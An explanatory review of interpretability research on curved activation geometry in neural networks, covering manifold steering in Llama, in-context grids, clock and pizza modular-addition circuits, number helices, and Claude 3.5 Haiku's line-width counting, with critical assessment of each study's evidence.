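| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

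The reverse test gave its weakest result for ages. For weekdays, an $R^2$ below 1 is unsurprising because, with 32 adjustable components and only eight output probabilities, many different paths could produce the same outputs. That explanation is less convincing for ages, which have 92 output probabilities.

### Three ways to measure a path

Wurgaft and colleagues describe each kind of steering as taking the shortest route under a different definition of length. A metric $G$ gives each small step a length that can depend on where the step starts and which way it goes. A path $\pi$ then has length

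$$L(\pi) = \int_0^1 \sqrt{\dot\pi(t)^\top\, G(\pi(t))\, \dot\pi(t)}\;dt .$$

Linear steering uses the flat metric, $G = I$, under which a step has the same length everywhere and the shortest route is a straight line.

Manifold steering corresponds to the density metric,

$$G(h) = \big(\alpha e^{-E(h)} + \beta\big)^{-1} I ,$$

where $e^{-E(h)}$ is large in regions where natural activations are common. This makes steps through empty regions longer. Suppose that $\alpha = 0.99$ and $\beta = 0.01$, and that the density is 1 on a weekday circle of radius one and 0 everywhere else. Steps on the circle keep their ordinary length, and steps elsewhere count ten times. The arc from Monday to Thursday still has length 2.69, but the straight line's length rises from 1.95 to nearly 20.

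The pullback metric ignores density and uses the outputs:

$$G(h) = J(h)^\top g\, J(h) + \epsilon I .$$

Here $J$ is the Jacobian, a table of how much each output changes when each coordinate of the activation changes slightly, and $g$ measures distances between outputs. A step is long if it changes the output a lot and very short if it leaves the output unchanged. The small term $\epsilon I$ prevents any step from having zero length.

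Wurgaft and colleagues claim that the density and pullback metrics give nearly the same routes, although the first is derived from activations and the second from outputs. Their language-model experiments support this only indirectly, because the researchers followed a fitted spline instead of estimating the density.

### How much follows from being close to the output

The two geometries are almost certain to align near the end of a network, although Goodfire's plain-language account, *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, calls their correspondence striking because they need not align at all. At layer 28, the final token's activation passes through only a few more layers before it determines the answer. Wurgaft and colleagues chose a late layer so that the model would have finished computing the answer. Averaging the activations for each correct answer then removes most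 of what distinguishes one question from another.

The main results could appear even if the days had no geometric relation to each other. Suppose the model had no circle and represented the seven answers as perpendicular vectors, each raising the score of its own day. The straight line from Monday to Thursday would contain mixtures of only those two days, so the answer would jump from one to the other. A curve drawn through the centroids in calendar order would pass through Tuesday and Wednesday, so the answer would change in order. Distances along the curves would match too, because any two curves that visit the same days in the same order with roughly equal steps have nearly proportional distances.

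This argument is about what the tests can distinguish. Llama's weekday circle is still real. The researchers took the weekday order from the centroids' positions in the first two principal components rather than imposing it. The straight-line correlation of 0.89 also points to a circle, since perpendicular vectors would all be equally far apart. For letters and ages, however, the researchers supplied the correct order when fitting the curves. Steering along a curve through the same centroids in a shuffled order would be a useful control.

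The comparison with linear steering is also uneven, because linear steering replaced the whole activation, while manifold steering replaced only the 64 components and kept the rest of the prompt's activation. Some of linear steering's extra energy may therefore come from losing other information about the prompt. The weekday energies are also small once spread over 50 points. On average, the overlap $\sum_i\sqrt{p_i q_i}$ with the nearest natural output was about 99% along the curve and 98% along the straight line, although a brief jump could still take a few outputs much further away. The corresponding figures for ages were about 90% and 76%.

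Gupta and colleagues tested how depth affects steering in the same model. At layer 2, they steered the weekday token in sentences like "On Monday, she missed her train" and measured the effect at the end of the sentence. Equal steps around the circle changed the output little near each day and a lot between days, so it moved in jumps. The same happened with Wurgaft and colleagues' arithmetic prompts. Steering at layer 28 changed the output more smoothly, which Gupta and colleagues attribute to how directly late activations determine the logits.

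The researchers also measured how strongly small changes at layer 2 affected layer 28. The effect was weakest in seven regions that ran outwards through the weekdays like spokes, which fits seven separate states better than a continuous circle. The evidence isn't conclusive, because part of the pattern came from the scores of the weekday names, and it's not yet clear whether low sensitivity reliably marks natural activations. Layer 2 also holds the day that the sentence mentions, while layer 28 holds the answer that the model is about to give.

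Positions between days on the circle do not seem to encode the time of day either. In prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", moving the activation halfway to the next or previous day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. Steps of the same size in a direction off the circle made the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later.

Prompts that expressed uncertainty between two days, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", moved the activation towards the centre of the circle rather than along the arc between those days. Wurgaft and colleagues found a compatible result in the larger Llama 3.1 70B. Questions that added more days made the model less certain, and their answers formed separate circles that together resembled a curved cylinder.

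### A car on a hill

Wurgaft and colleagues also tried steering a small network they trained on Mountain Car, a game in which a car must build up momentum to escape a valley. The network predicts each frame from the previous frame and the player's action. Its encoder turns each frame into a point with 64 coordinates, and these points lie along a curve ordered by the car's position.

When the researchers moved along the curve, the predicted frames showed the car travelling smoothly up the hill. When they moved along the straight line, the car blurred and then jumped to its destination. These frames are good evidence that steering along the curve works better, because the network produced them.

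The distance correlations are much weaker evidence, although they look even stronger, at 0.99 along the curve and 0.06 in a straight line. The researchers calculated each position's probability from the distance between the encoder's activation and the average activation for that position, so both curves describe the same activations. The reverse test has the same problem, because matching those probabilities amounts to bringing the activation back to the curve.

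### Grids that a model learns from a prompt

Regularities in the training data can explain the weekday circle, but not a shape that a model builds from one prompt. In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) placed arbitrary words on a grid. They then gave language models a random walk on the grid, a long list in which each word is a randomly chosen horizontal or vertical neighbour of the one before. With enough of the list in the prompt, the words' activations rearranged to match the grid.

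One measure of this is the normalised Dirichlet energy, which has nothing to do with the steering energy above:

$$\frac{\sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\,\lVert h_i - h_j\rVert^2}{\sum_{i,j}\lVert h_i - h_j\rVert^2},$$

where $h_i$ is the average activation for word $i$ and $A_{ij}$ is 1 for neighbours and 0 otherwise. If all 25 words on a five-by-five grid were equally far apart, the value would be 0.13. If their activations formed a perfect flat grid, it would be 0.016.

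Wurgaft and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B walks of 2,048 words on such a grid and fitted a curved sheet to the activations. The sheet resembled part of a sphere, which they attribute to the walk visiting the middle more often than the edges. Distances along the sheet correlated at 0.99 with distances along the output sheet, compared with 0.90 for straight-line distances. Steering across the sheet changed the predicted column but not the row, and steering down it did the reverse. The researchers used each word's true row and column to fit the sheet, so the experiment shows that these coordinates work for steering, but not that someone could have found them from the activations alone.

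Wurgaft and colleagues argue that, because the grid is new to the model, the match in this case suggests that the geometry of the activations constrains the outputs. But a simple copying mechanism could produce both the geometry and the outputs. Many transformers have induction heads, which find earlier occurrences of the current word and copy information about what came next. On a random walk, the next word is always a neighbour, so these heads would copy information about neighbours.

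Suppose that each word starts with its own perpendicular unit vector, and that copying adds the average of its four neighbours' vectors. Away from the edges, the cosine similarity between two words becomes 0.4 if they are neighbours, 0.1 if they are diagonal to each other, 0.05 if they are two steps apart in a straight line, and zero beyond that. PCA of similarities like these finds slow waves across the rows and columns, as it does for places on a map, and so produces a grid. The copied vectors also correctly raise the scores of the words that can come next. Copying is therefore enough to produce a rough grid, though this calculation doesn't show that Llama forms its grid this way. If it does, the grid is a by-product of next-word prediction and may not help with other tasks.

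### Whether the grid helps with another task

Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, tested four open models from the Gemma 3 and OLMo 2 families on walks through grids and lines of words. They first tested the effect of a short delay between the walk and the answer. When the walk was part of the model's own reply, the models reliably continued it with a valid word. They struggled when the walk was in the user's message, which put a few formatting tokens before the answer. The activations matched the grid or line equally well in both cases.

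In a second task, the prompt gave a walk and then example pairs that followed a rule, such as "move two steps down". The model had to apply the rule to a new word. Most scores were low, and the best, on a four-by-four grid, were around 40%. For one-step rules, a model could have scored 33% on that grid by picking at random among the words it had seen next to the given one. Two-step rules are a better test because the two words in a pair never appear next to each other in the walk.

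The models could often learn the rule itself, and some scored above 75% on the four-by-four grid when the prompt listed each word's coordinates. When they had to rely on the walk, the words' activations matched the grid less closely in the example pairs than in the walk. Lepori and colleagues conclude that the grid is largely inert, meaning people can decode it from the activations but the model does not use it for the task.

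The researchers also tested four reasoning models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which write out intermediate steps before answering. These models did better on lines, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. The researchers could not examine the models' activations, so they could not tell whether the models had an internal grid.

Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) found in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* that solved examples can help models use the grid. Each example contained a complete walk, the rule and the right answer, but with different words in each position, so a model could not copy the answer. Lepori and colleagues had earlier had little success with solved examples that kept the same words in the same places. With the new examples, accuracy on a rule of moving two steps to the right rose in all three Qwen3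 models and on all five kinds of graph, levelling off as the number of examples approached 32. Examples from a graph of a different shape also helped.

The extra examples moved the grid in activation space without making it clearer. A linear probe identified neighbouring words about equally well with no examples and with 32, and the Dirichlet energy barely changed, so neither measure could have predicted when the models would succeed. As the number of examples grew, the grid shifted in directions nearly perpendicular to the subspace it had occupied, and probes trained on activations with examples could no longer recover the grid from activations without them.

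To test whether the models used the relocated grid, Matsutani and colleagues removed the probe's subspace, trained a new probe on what remained, and repeated the process, since one removal could leave copies elsewhere. They compared the damage with that from removing random subspaces of the same size. The extra damage from removing the grid was greater when the prompt included solved examples, which suggests that the examples led the models to rely on it. However, random subspaces may contain nothing that the task needs, so removing other task-relevant information would be a stricter control.

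## Modular addition, where one circle serves different algorithms

Researchers have to trace a model's computation through the weights, from input to answer, to find out what it computes from a shape it uses. They have come closest to doing this in small networks trained on modular addition, where the same circle supports more than one way of computing the answer.

Modular addition means adding two numbers $a$ and $b$, dividing by a fixed modulus $p$ and keeping the remainder. With a modulus of 12, as on a clock face, 8 + 9 is 17, which leaves a remainder of 5. The network receives $a$ and $b$ as arbitrary tokens and has to pick $(a+b) \bmod p$ from $p$ possible answers.

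In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add pairs of numbers modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon answered every training pair correctly but did badly on the rest. Its accuracy on unseen pairs climbed to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking.

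### Adding two angles

Nanda and colleagues concluded that the network places each number on a circle and adds the angles. The number $a$ sits at the angle $wa$, where $w = 2\pi k/p$, and the whole number $k$ is the circle's frequency. The embedding supplies the cosine and sine of each angle, and the attention and MLP layers combine them:

$$\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa \cos wb - \sin wa \sin wb,$$
$$\sin w(a+b) = \sin wa \cos wb + \cos wa \sin wb.$$

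The output weights then give each candidate answer $c$ the logit

$$\cos w(a+b-c) = \cos w(a+b)\cos wc + \sin w(a+b)\sin wc,$$

which is largest when $c$ is the right answer.

For 8 + 9 with a modulus of 12 and $k=1$, each step is 30°. The number 8 is at 240°, with coordinates (−0.5, −0.87), and 9 is at 270°, with coordinates (0, −1). The identities give a cosine of $(-0.5)(0) - (-0.87)(-1) = -0.87$ and a sine of $(-0.87)(0) + (-0.5)(-1) = 0.5$. These are the coordinates of 5, at 150°. The logit is 1 for the answer 5, 0.87 for 4 and 6, and −1 for 11, which is on the opposite side of the circle from 5.

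With a modulus of 113, a single circle would barely separate the right answer, which would score 1, from its neighbours, which would score 0.998. The network therefore adds the logits from five circles, with frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Numbers that are neighbours on one circle are usually far apart on another, so only the right answer scores highly on all five. If the circles had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and the best wrong answer 2.59.

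### Why the explanation is convincing

The weights fit this account closely. The matrix that converts the MLP's 512 neurons into logits has almost nothing in it except ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. Along the cosine direction for frequency 14, the neurons' combined activation was mainly

$$44.6\cos wa\cos wb - 43.6\sin wa\sin wb.$$

The identity requires the two coefficients to be equal in size, and they nearly are. The predicted functions explained 93% to 98% of the variance along the ten directions.

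Nanda and colleagues then used ablations to test whether the network depends on these parts. Deleting any of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss considerably, while deleting any other frequency did no harm. Deleting everything except the terms for the five frequencies lowered the loss by 70%, so the deleted part was mostly noise. Removing the ten directions from the MLP's activations raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 that would result from giving every answer the same probability.

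Two measures based on the algorithm show what happened before the jump in accuracy. Restricted loss, computed using only the five frequencies, shows how well the network would do with the final algorithm alone. Excluded loss, computed on the training pairs with those frequencies removed, shows how much the network relies on memorisation.

For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised the training pairs without using the five frequencies. From then until about pass 9,400, it gradually came to rely on the circles. The excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall, although accuracy on unseen pairs hardly changed. In the last phase, weight decay (a training penalty on large weights) removed the memorised answers, and performance on unseen pairs suddenly improved. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that researchers typically derive such measures from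 the finished mechanism and apply them to earlier stages of training. These measures can explain a jump after it happens, but Nanda and colleagues had no way to predict when one would happen.

The circles and the operations on them account for nearly all of this network's output, and they also explain its training history.

### Averaging two points

A circular embedding does not determine which operations the network performs next. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compares two one-layer transformers on addition modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, which provides a way to multiply because it scales the information from one token by a weight that can depend on another. The other had its attention weights fixed at the same value, so its attention could only add. Both reached full accuracy, and the main components of both embeddings were almost perfect circles.

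Zhong and colleagues call the method of adding angles the clock. They proposed that the network with fixed attention uses another method, the pizza, which averages the two points. For 8 + 9, the average of (−0.5, −0.87) and (0, −1) is (−0.25, −0.93), which lies inside the circle at an angle of 255°. The average for 2 + 3, which also equals 5, lies at 75°. The midpoints of all pairs that add up to 5 lie on the line through these two averages and the centre, and doubling either angle gives 150°, the position of 5. The network only has to work out which line the midpoint is on. The regions closest to each line look like slices of pizza.

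Doubling the angle does not require multiplication, because for any angle $t$,

$$|\cos t| - |\sin t| \approx \cos 2t.$$

ReLU neurons can compute absolute values, since $|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. For the midpoint of 8 and 9, the difference between the absolute values of its coordinates is 0.25 − 0.93 = −0.68, which becomes the new horizontal coordinate. Doing the same with axes turned by 45° gives the new vertical coordinate, 0.35. The point (−0.68, 0.35) is at 153°, and the resulting logits are 0.77 for 5, 0.68 for 6 and 0.65 for 4. The approximation is rough, but the correct answer, 5, still has the highest logit. Zhong and colleagues found a more complicated version of this circuit in their trained network.

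If the doubling were exact, the two methods would give these logits:

$$Q_{\text{clock}} = \cos w(a+b-c), \qquad Q_{\text{pizza}} = \Big|\cos \tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\Big|\cos w(a+b-c).$$

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. It makes the pizza's logits depend on how far apart the two inputs are:

| Sum (modulus 12) | Steps apart | Clock logit for right answer | Pizza logit for right answer |
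|---|---|---|---|
| 8 + 9 = 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 7 + 10 = 5 | 3 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 0 + 5 = 5 | 5 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 2 + 8 = 10 | 6 | 1 | 0 |

In the last row, 2 and 8 are opposite each other on the circle, and so are 3 and 9. Both pairs have the centre as their midpoint, even though 2 + 8 is 10 and 3 + 9 is 0, so a single pizza cannot determine either sum. With an odd modulus, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs still give only a weak signal.

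### Telling the two apart

Zhong and colleagues found this pattern in the outputs when they reduced each network's embedding to a single circle and checked which sums the network still got right. The fixed-attention network's accuracy fell to zero for certain differences between $a$ and $b$, while the ordinary network's accuracy did not depend on the difference. With one circle, the fixed-attention network answered 33% of all sums correctly. With three, it reached 91%, because inputs that are opposite on one circle are closer on another. The ordinary network needed only three circles to reach 100%.

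To sort networks automatically, they grouped the input pairs by difference, measured how much the correct logit varied within each group, and divided the average across groups by the variation over all pairs. A score near zero means the difference almost entirely determines the correct logit, as expected for the pizza algorithm. The fixed-attention network scored 0.17 and the ordinary one 0.85. They also compared how a logit responds to small changes in the embeddings of $a$ and $b$. These responses are the same when the embeddings are averaged, as in the pizza, but generally differ when they are multiplied, as in the clock. Their similarity was 99% in the fixed-attention network and 33% in the ordinary one.

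A good fit between a formula and the logits is weaker evidence, because someone who tests only the clock formula could easily mistake the pizza algorithm for the clock algorithm. On isolated circles, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the fixed-attention network's logits, but the clock formula also explained 75%. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports that the terms of either formula explain 81% of the variance in artificial logits made with the other. The pizza formula's extra factor averages $2/\pi$ and its square averages ½, so the clock formula explains $(2/\pi)^2/\tfrac12$, or 81%, of the variance in pizza logits.

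Zhong and colleagues also trained networks whose attention was partway between fixed and ordinary. As attention became less uniform, the networks' scores switched quite sharply from pizza-like to clock-like. Wider networks switched only once attention was even less uniform. Some networks appeared to combine the two methods. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers and 6% to 12% of the deeper ones counted as circular. The embeddings of the others included lines and looping curves, which Zhong and colleagues left mostly unexplained.

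### One scheme or two algorithms?

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) later argued that these networks have more in common than the two names suggest. They compare the networks to the Chinese remainder theorem, in which each remainder narrows the candidates for a number until only one is left. For example, 10 is the only whole number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13.

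A prime modulus has no smaller factors to use this way. But a neuron that is active on one arc of a circle still narrows the candidates to the numbers on that arc, and neurons on circles of other frequencies narrow them differently. McCracken and colleagues proved that the number of randomly chosen frequencies sufficient for one answer to score clearly above the rest grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. In clock, pizza and MLP networks, the number of frequencies did grow roughly logarithmically. With a modulus of 66, the networks also tended to learn frequencies that share a factor with 66, for which the comparison with the Chinese remainder theorem is exact.

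McCracken and colleagues say that very different clock and pizza circuits could carry out this scheme, so their account doesn't contradict that of Zhong and colleagues.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, make a stronger claim, that the clock doesn't occur naturally in these transformers. They examined the numbers that enter the MLP's neurons, before ReLU, for all neurons that share a frequency. Most of these inputs have the form

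$$\cos(wa + \phi) + \cos(wb + \phi').$$

If $\phi$ and $\phi'$ are equal in every neuron, the group receives only the sum of the two points on the circle, and the inputs for all pairs $(a,b)$ fill a flat disc, as in the pizza algorithm. If the two phases vary independently, the group receives both points, and the pairs form a torus (the surface of a doughnut) in four dimensions. In the clock algorithm, all pairs with the same answer would already be at a single point on a circle.

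Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues downloaded a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published. Both had the disc, and two principal components explained over 99% of the variance in each. Across hundreds of newly trained networks, the phases were distributed similarly with fixed and ordinary attention. A plain MLP that received the two embeddings side by side, rather than added together, formed the torus instead.

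The disc is compatible with most of Nanda and colleagues' evidence, which concerns the neurons' outputs and the logits, because ReLU can turn a sum of waves in $a$ and $b$ into a signal that contains waves in $a+b$. But with a disc, the angles would be added mainly in the MLP rather than in attention.

The two kinds of transformer still differ. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues recalculated Zhong and colleagues' measures and found that the scores overlapped, so neither measure always identifies the type of attention. But the distributions of gradient similarity were still far apart. Some neurons in the ordinary-attention networks also received the clock's wave in $a+b$ before ReLU, mixed with the pizza's sum. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also conclude from the recalculated measures that neither transformer simply adds vectors, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that both use the same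 disc.

The difference between the output patterns may be one of degree. Zhong and colleagues noticed that each main circle in their pizza network had a companion with twice its frequency. Doubling 2 and 8 gives 4 and 16, which are the same point on a twelve-step circle, so the companion gives its strongest signal for exactly those pairs that defeat the main circle. With $u = w(a-b)/2$, the pizza's extra factor is approximately

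$$|\cos u| \approx \frac{2}{\pi} + \frac{4}{3\pi}\cos 2u,$$

and the companion contributes a multiple of $-\cos 2u$. Adding 0.42 of the companion cancels the second term. The factor then varies only between 0.42 and 0.72, instead of between 0 and 1, and the clock formula explains about 99% of the variance. A pizza network could therefore come to look like a clock just by relying more on the companions. In the network that Zhong and colleagues studied, the companions had little influence on the answer.

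The evidence for two cleanly separate algorithms is therefore weaker than it first appeared. For interpreting geometry, it matters more that a circular embedding can still feed into a disc, a torus or a mixture, and that the resulting networks depend differently on the distance between the inputs. We cannot tell from the embedding circle alone which sums would fail if the other circles were removed.

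### A helix of numbers in language models

Large language models also represent numbers on circles. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B add two numbers from 0 to 99. They modelled the activation for a number $a$ as a linear combination of $a$ and the sines and cosines of $2\pi a/T$, with periods $T$ of 2, 5, 10 and 100. A straight line combined with one circle traces a helix, and they also call the version with four circles a helix.

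The periods suit decimal numbers. On the circle with period 10, each step is 36°, so 6 is at 216° and 8 is at 288°. Their angles add up to 504°, or 144° after subtracting a full turn, which is the position of every number that ends in 4. The circle with period 100 separates 14 from 4 and 24.

The periods of 2, 5 and 10 came from peaks in a frequency analysis of GPT-J's activations. Kantamneni and Tegmark chose 100 partly because people count in tens. So the shape began as a fit, which they then tested by intervention. They ran GPT-J with the wrong first number, replaced the activation at that number with the helix's prediction for the right one, and measured how much the logit for the right answer rose. For comparison, they used the whole original activation, its first nine principal components, and a polynomial curve with nine terms:

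| Task | Whole activation | Helix | Principal components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a + b$ | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| $a - 23$ | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| $a \bmod 2$ | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| $a$ divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| $1.5a$ | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| Solve $x - a = 0$ | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

For addition, the helix recovered 86% of the effect of the whole activation. A helix fitted to the numbers in a random order had no such effect, and deleting the helix's dimensions did about as much damage as deleting the entire activation. This is strong evidence that GPT-J uses the helix to add. In the last three tasks, the principal components did better than the helix, so the activations contain something useful that the helix doesn't capture.

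Kantamneni and Tegmark also claim that the models add with the clock algorithm. In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for $a$ and $b$ to the final token, MLPs in layers 14 to 18 produce a helix for $a+b$, and later layers turn it into the answer. At some layers, patching in the nine-term helix for $a+b$ worked better than patching in 27 principal components.

The intervention is evidence that the model represents the sum on a helix and uses it, but it is not direct evidence for the clock. A pizza would also produce a circle for $a+b$, though the circle's radius would depend on the difference between the inputs. Kantamneni and Tegmark take the helix for $a+b$ as compelling evidence for the clock because computing it is central to that algorithm, but it is central to the pizza too. A better test would check whether the correct answer's logit falls as the two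 inputs move towards opposite sides of a circle.

### An adder that Llama reuses

Feucht and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B adds months and weekdays as ordinary numbers, which suggests that one mechanism serves several tasks. They located this mechanism in the MLP of layer 18. Just before this MLP, swapping the part of the activation that holds the starting month, weekday or hour changed the answer as predicted in over 95% of cases. When they made the swap just after the MLP, the success rate for months was about 80 percentage points lower, presumably because the MLP had already combined the month with the number to be added.

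Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes on ordinary sums to find the circles that Llama uses for decimal addition, then used the same probes to steer the model on the other tasks. For "four months after March", the internal sum is 7. Moving the activation to the positions for 6 should change the answer from July to June, and such interventions generally shifted probability to the predicted answer. Because the probes' training data contained no questions about months, this result is better evidence for a shared mechanism than results from newly trained probes would be. But the researchers had to make the circles ten times their natural size, which pushes the activations far outside their usual range. They acknowledge that steering with these circles alone may not fully override the model's later computation.

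The mechanism also explains some of Llama's mistakes. The model often gets questions like "twenty months after October" wrong. But in 63% of transfers from such questions to addition prompts, it gave the correct sum (30 in this example), so it had often added correctly and then failed to convert the sum into a month.

In layer 18, Feucht and colleagues identified 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the total, that take part in addition in all the tasks. The neurons fall into groups with different periods. For example, a neuron whose activation repeats every ten numbers adds its output mainly to the plane of the circle with period 10. Goodfire's *The Neural Geometry Series* (2026) calls the mechanism a general-purpose addition module. The evidence for the groups of neurons is how well their activation patterns fit the directions they write to, while the evidence that the tasks share a numerical sum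 comes from the interventions.

Llama's MLPs multiply together two values computed from the activation, unlike the ReLU layers in the small networks. An MLP in Llama could therefore do the multiplication that the clock algorithm needs, so attention's inability to multiply wouldn't be a reason to expect the pizza algorithm there.

### Similar number circles in many models

*Convergent Evolution* (2026) examines how widely language models share these number circles. It measures the embeddings of number tokens in two ways. The first is a frequency analysis, in which a peak at period 10 means that some part of the embedding repeats every ten numbers. The second tests whether a probe can identify a number's remainder after division by 2, 5 or 10.

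An LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time, had clear frequency peaks, but probes struggled to recover the remainders. The embeddings of numbers with the same last digit varied so much that they overlapped with those of numbers ending in other digits. A frequency peak is therefore not enough to show that a network separates numbers by remainder, although several earlier studies had drawn that kind of conclusion from one.

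In language models with 124 million to 671 billion parameters, the probes recovered remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly. This is good evidence that very different models arrive at similar representations of numbers. But both measurements describe only the embeddings, before any addition takes place, so they can't show that the models add in the same way. The clock and pizza networks also had similar embeddings, even though they added differently.

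## How Claude 3.5 Haiku counts characters in a line

Lines in source code, old emails and court rulings often stop before a fixed width, so a model that predicts such text has to detect when a line is full. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains how Anthropic's large language model Claude 3.5 Haiku does this, tracing a computation on curved shapes through most of the model.

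The model receives text as a list of token numbers, which don't include each token's length in characters, so it can't see the margin as a person can. In the main example from Gurnee and colleagues, two finished lines of 49 and 47 characters are followed by "element with atomic number 13, also called". This unfinished line has 42 characters, and the limit is 50. The next word, "aluminum", needs nine more with its space, so the right prediction is a newline. In a second prompt, the atomic number is 50, and the next word, "tin", needs only four and fits. The model therefore has to combine the number of characters already in the line, the line width and the length of a word it has not yet written.

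Haiku also has to estimate the line width, which isn't given in the prompt. The two finished lines are compatible with any limit from 49 to 52, and "aluminum" would fit if the limit were 51 or 52. Haiku gave the newline a probability of 0.79.

To study the skill, the researchers removed the newlines from ordinary prose and rewrapped it at widths from 15 to 150 characters. Haiku adapted to every width, usually by the third line.

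### Adding up token lengths

The count comes mainly from attention heads, the components that move information from earlier tokens to the current one. A head multiplies the current token's activation by one matrix to get a query, and each earlier token's activation by another to get a key. The larger the inner product of query and key, the more weight the head gives that token. The weights add up to 1, so the head computes a weighted average, and the average length of the tokens in a line does not grow as the line gets longer.

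The previous newline offers a way round this. Gurnee and colleagues describe a simplified head that gives each token in the line a small weight $\alpha$ and leaves the rest of its weight on the newline, which contributes nothing. If the $j$ tokens have lengths $\ell_1, \dots, \ell_j$ and $u$ is a fixed direction, the output is

$$(1-\alpha j)\cdot 0 + \alpha\sum_{t=1}^{j}\ell_t\,u = \alpha\,(\text{characters so far})\,u .$$

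With $\alpha = 0.05$, a line of 42 characters gives $2.1u$. The method works for up to 20 tokens, at which point the newline's weight is zero and can't fall further.

Haiku's real attention heads are cruder. For about the first four tokens of a line, one head in the first layer attends to the newline, and its output favours counts of 5 to 20 characters. Once it no longer attends to the newline, its output favours a count of about 40, the length of eight average tokens, adjusted down if the recent tokens are short and up if they are long. Other heads stop attending to the newline at different distances from it.

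The output of each first-layer head lies almost on a straight line. The lines point in different directions and the heads switch at different counts, so the sum of their outputs follows a curve. Five first-layer heads predict the count with an $R^2$ of 0.93, and eleven heads from the first two layers reach 0.97. The researchers left out the MLPs because attention changed the count about four times as much as the MLPs did.

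### A curve in six dimensions

Gurnee and colleagues averaged the residual stream after these early layers for each count from 1 to 150. Six principal components captured 95% of the variance between the averages. The averages lie in order of count along a twisting curve, which looks like a helix in the first three components. The curve has an intrinsic dimension of one and an extrinsic dimension of about six.

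Ten features from a sparse dictionary, similar to those of a sparse autoencoder, each cover part of the curve. Each feature is active over a range of character counts, and the ranges overlap and get wider further along the line. For example, one feature for counts of about 35 to 55 and another for about 45 to 65 were both active at the word "called".

The researchers then tested whether the model uses the curve. When they deleted its subspace from one early layer, predictions became much worse only where the next token was a newline. In a more precise test, they changed the count at the end of the "aluminum" prompt from 42 to another value $c$ by swapping the averages:

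$$x' = x - \mu_{42} + \mu_c .$$

They did this in three neighbouring layers and adjusted the word before "called" to match. Changing only the six dimensions of the curve was enough to change whether the model broke the line. The swap is better evidence than the deletion, which could disrupt the model just by producing an unusual activation, but it was tested on only one prompt.

The early count is approximate. Probes trained after the second layer were typically off by about five characters, which is a large error when a word misses the limit by only one. The curve separates neighbouring counts more sharply in the next layers.

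### Comparing the count with the width

The model stores the width of each finished line on the newline token that ends it, along a second curve. Attention heads that Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads compare the two curves. Each head makes its query from the current count and its key from the line width, and its matrices rotate one curve relative to the other.

A single circle shows how this works. Suppose that count $i$ is at angle $\omega i$ and width $k$ is at angle $\omega k$. If the head turns the counts forward by $\omega\varepsilon$, the inner product is

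$$\cos\omega(k - i - \varepsilon),$$

which is largest when exactly $\varepsilon$ characters remain. A head with $\varepsilon = 5$ responds most strongly at 45 characters when the width is 50, and at 115 when it is 120, so one rotation works for lines of any width.

The weights fit this description. Gurnee and colleagues compared the probe directions for counts with those for widths. In the residual stream, their cosine similarity peaked at only about 0.25, where the count equalled the width. Applying the boundary head's matrices raised the peak to almost 1 and moved it to widths slightly larger than the count. A random head from the same layer produced almost no pattern, so the alignment is not a side effect of projecting the curves into a head's smaller space.

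One boundary head is not enough to determine how many characters remain, because its output can be nearly the same for different distances. The first head the researchers examined gave similar outputs with 5 and 17 characters remaining. After finding this head, they correctly predicted others with different offsets. Three heads in the same layer have outputs that each change most over a different range of distances. These outputs add up to an evenly spaced curve for the number of characters remaining, which lies mostly in two dimensions. Deleting those two dimensions again mainly affected the prediction of newlines, and replacing the estimate in the "aluminum" prompt changed whether the model broke the line.

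### Why a single direction would not do

If the count and the width each lay along one direction, a head could only multiply them. At a count of 42, the product would be 2,100 for a width of 50 and 4,200 for a width of 100, so the head would respond more to the line with more room left. Gurnee and colleagues give this as one reason for the extra dimensions. The argument has a gap, since a head that also had a constant could compute the count minus the width, $i - k$, which rises steadily as the line fills up. But that score could not peak at a chosen distance, as the boundary heads' scores do.

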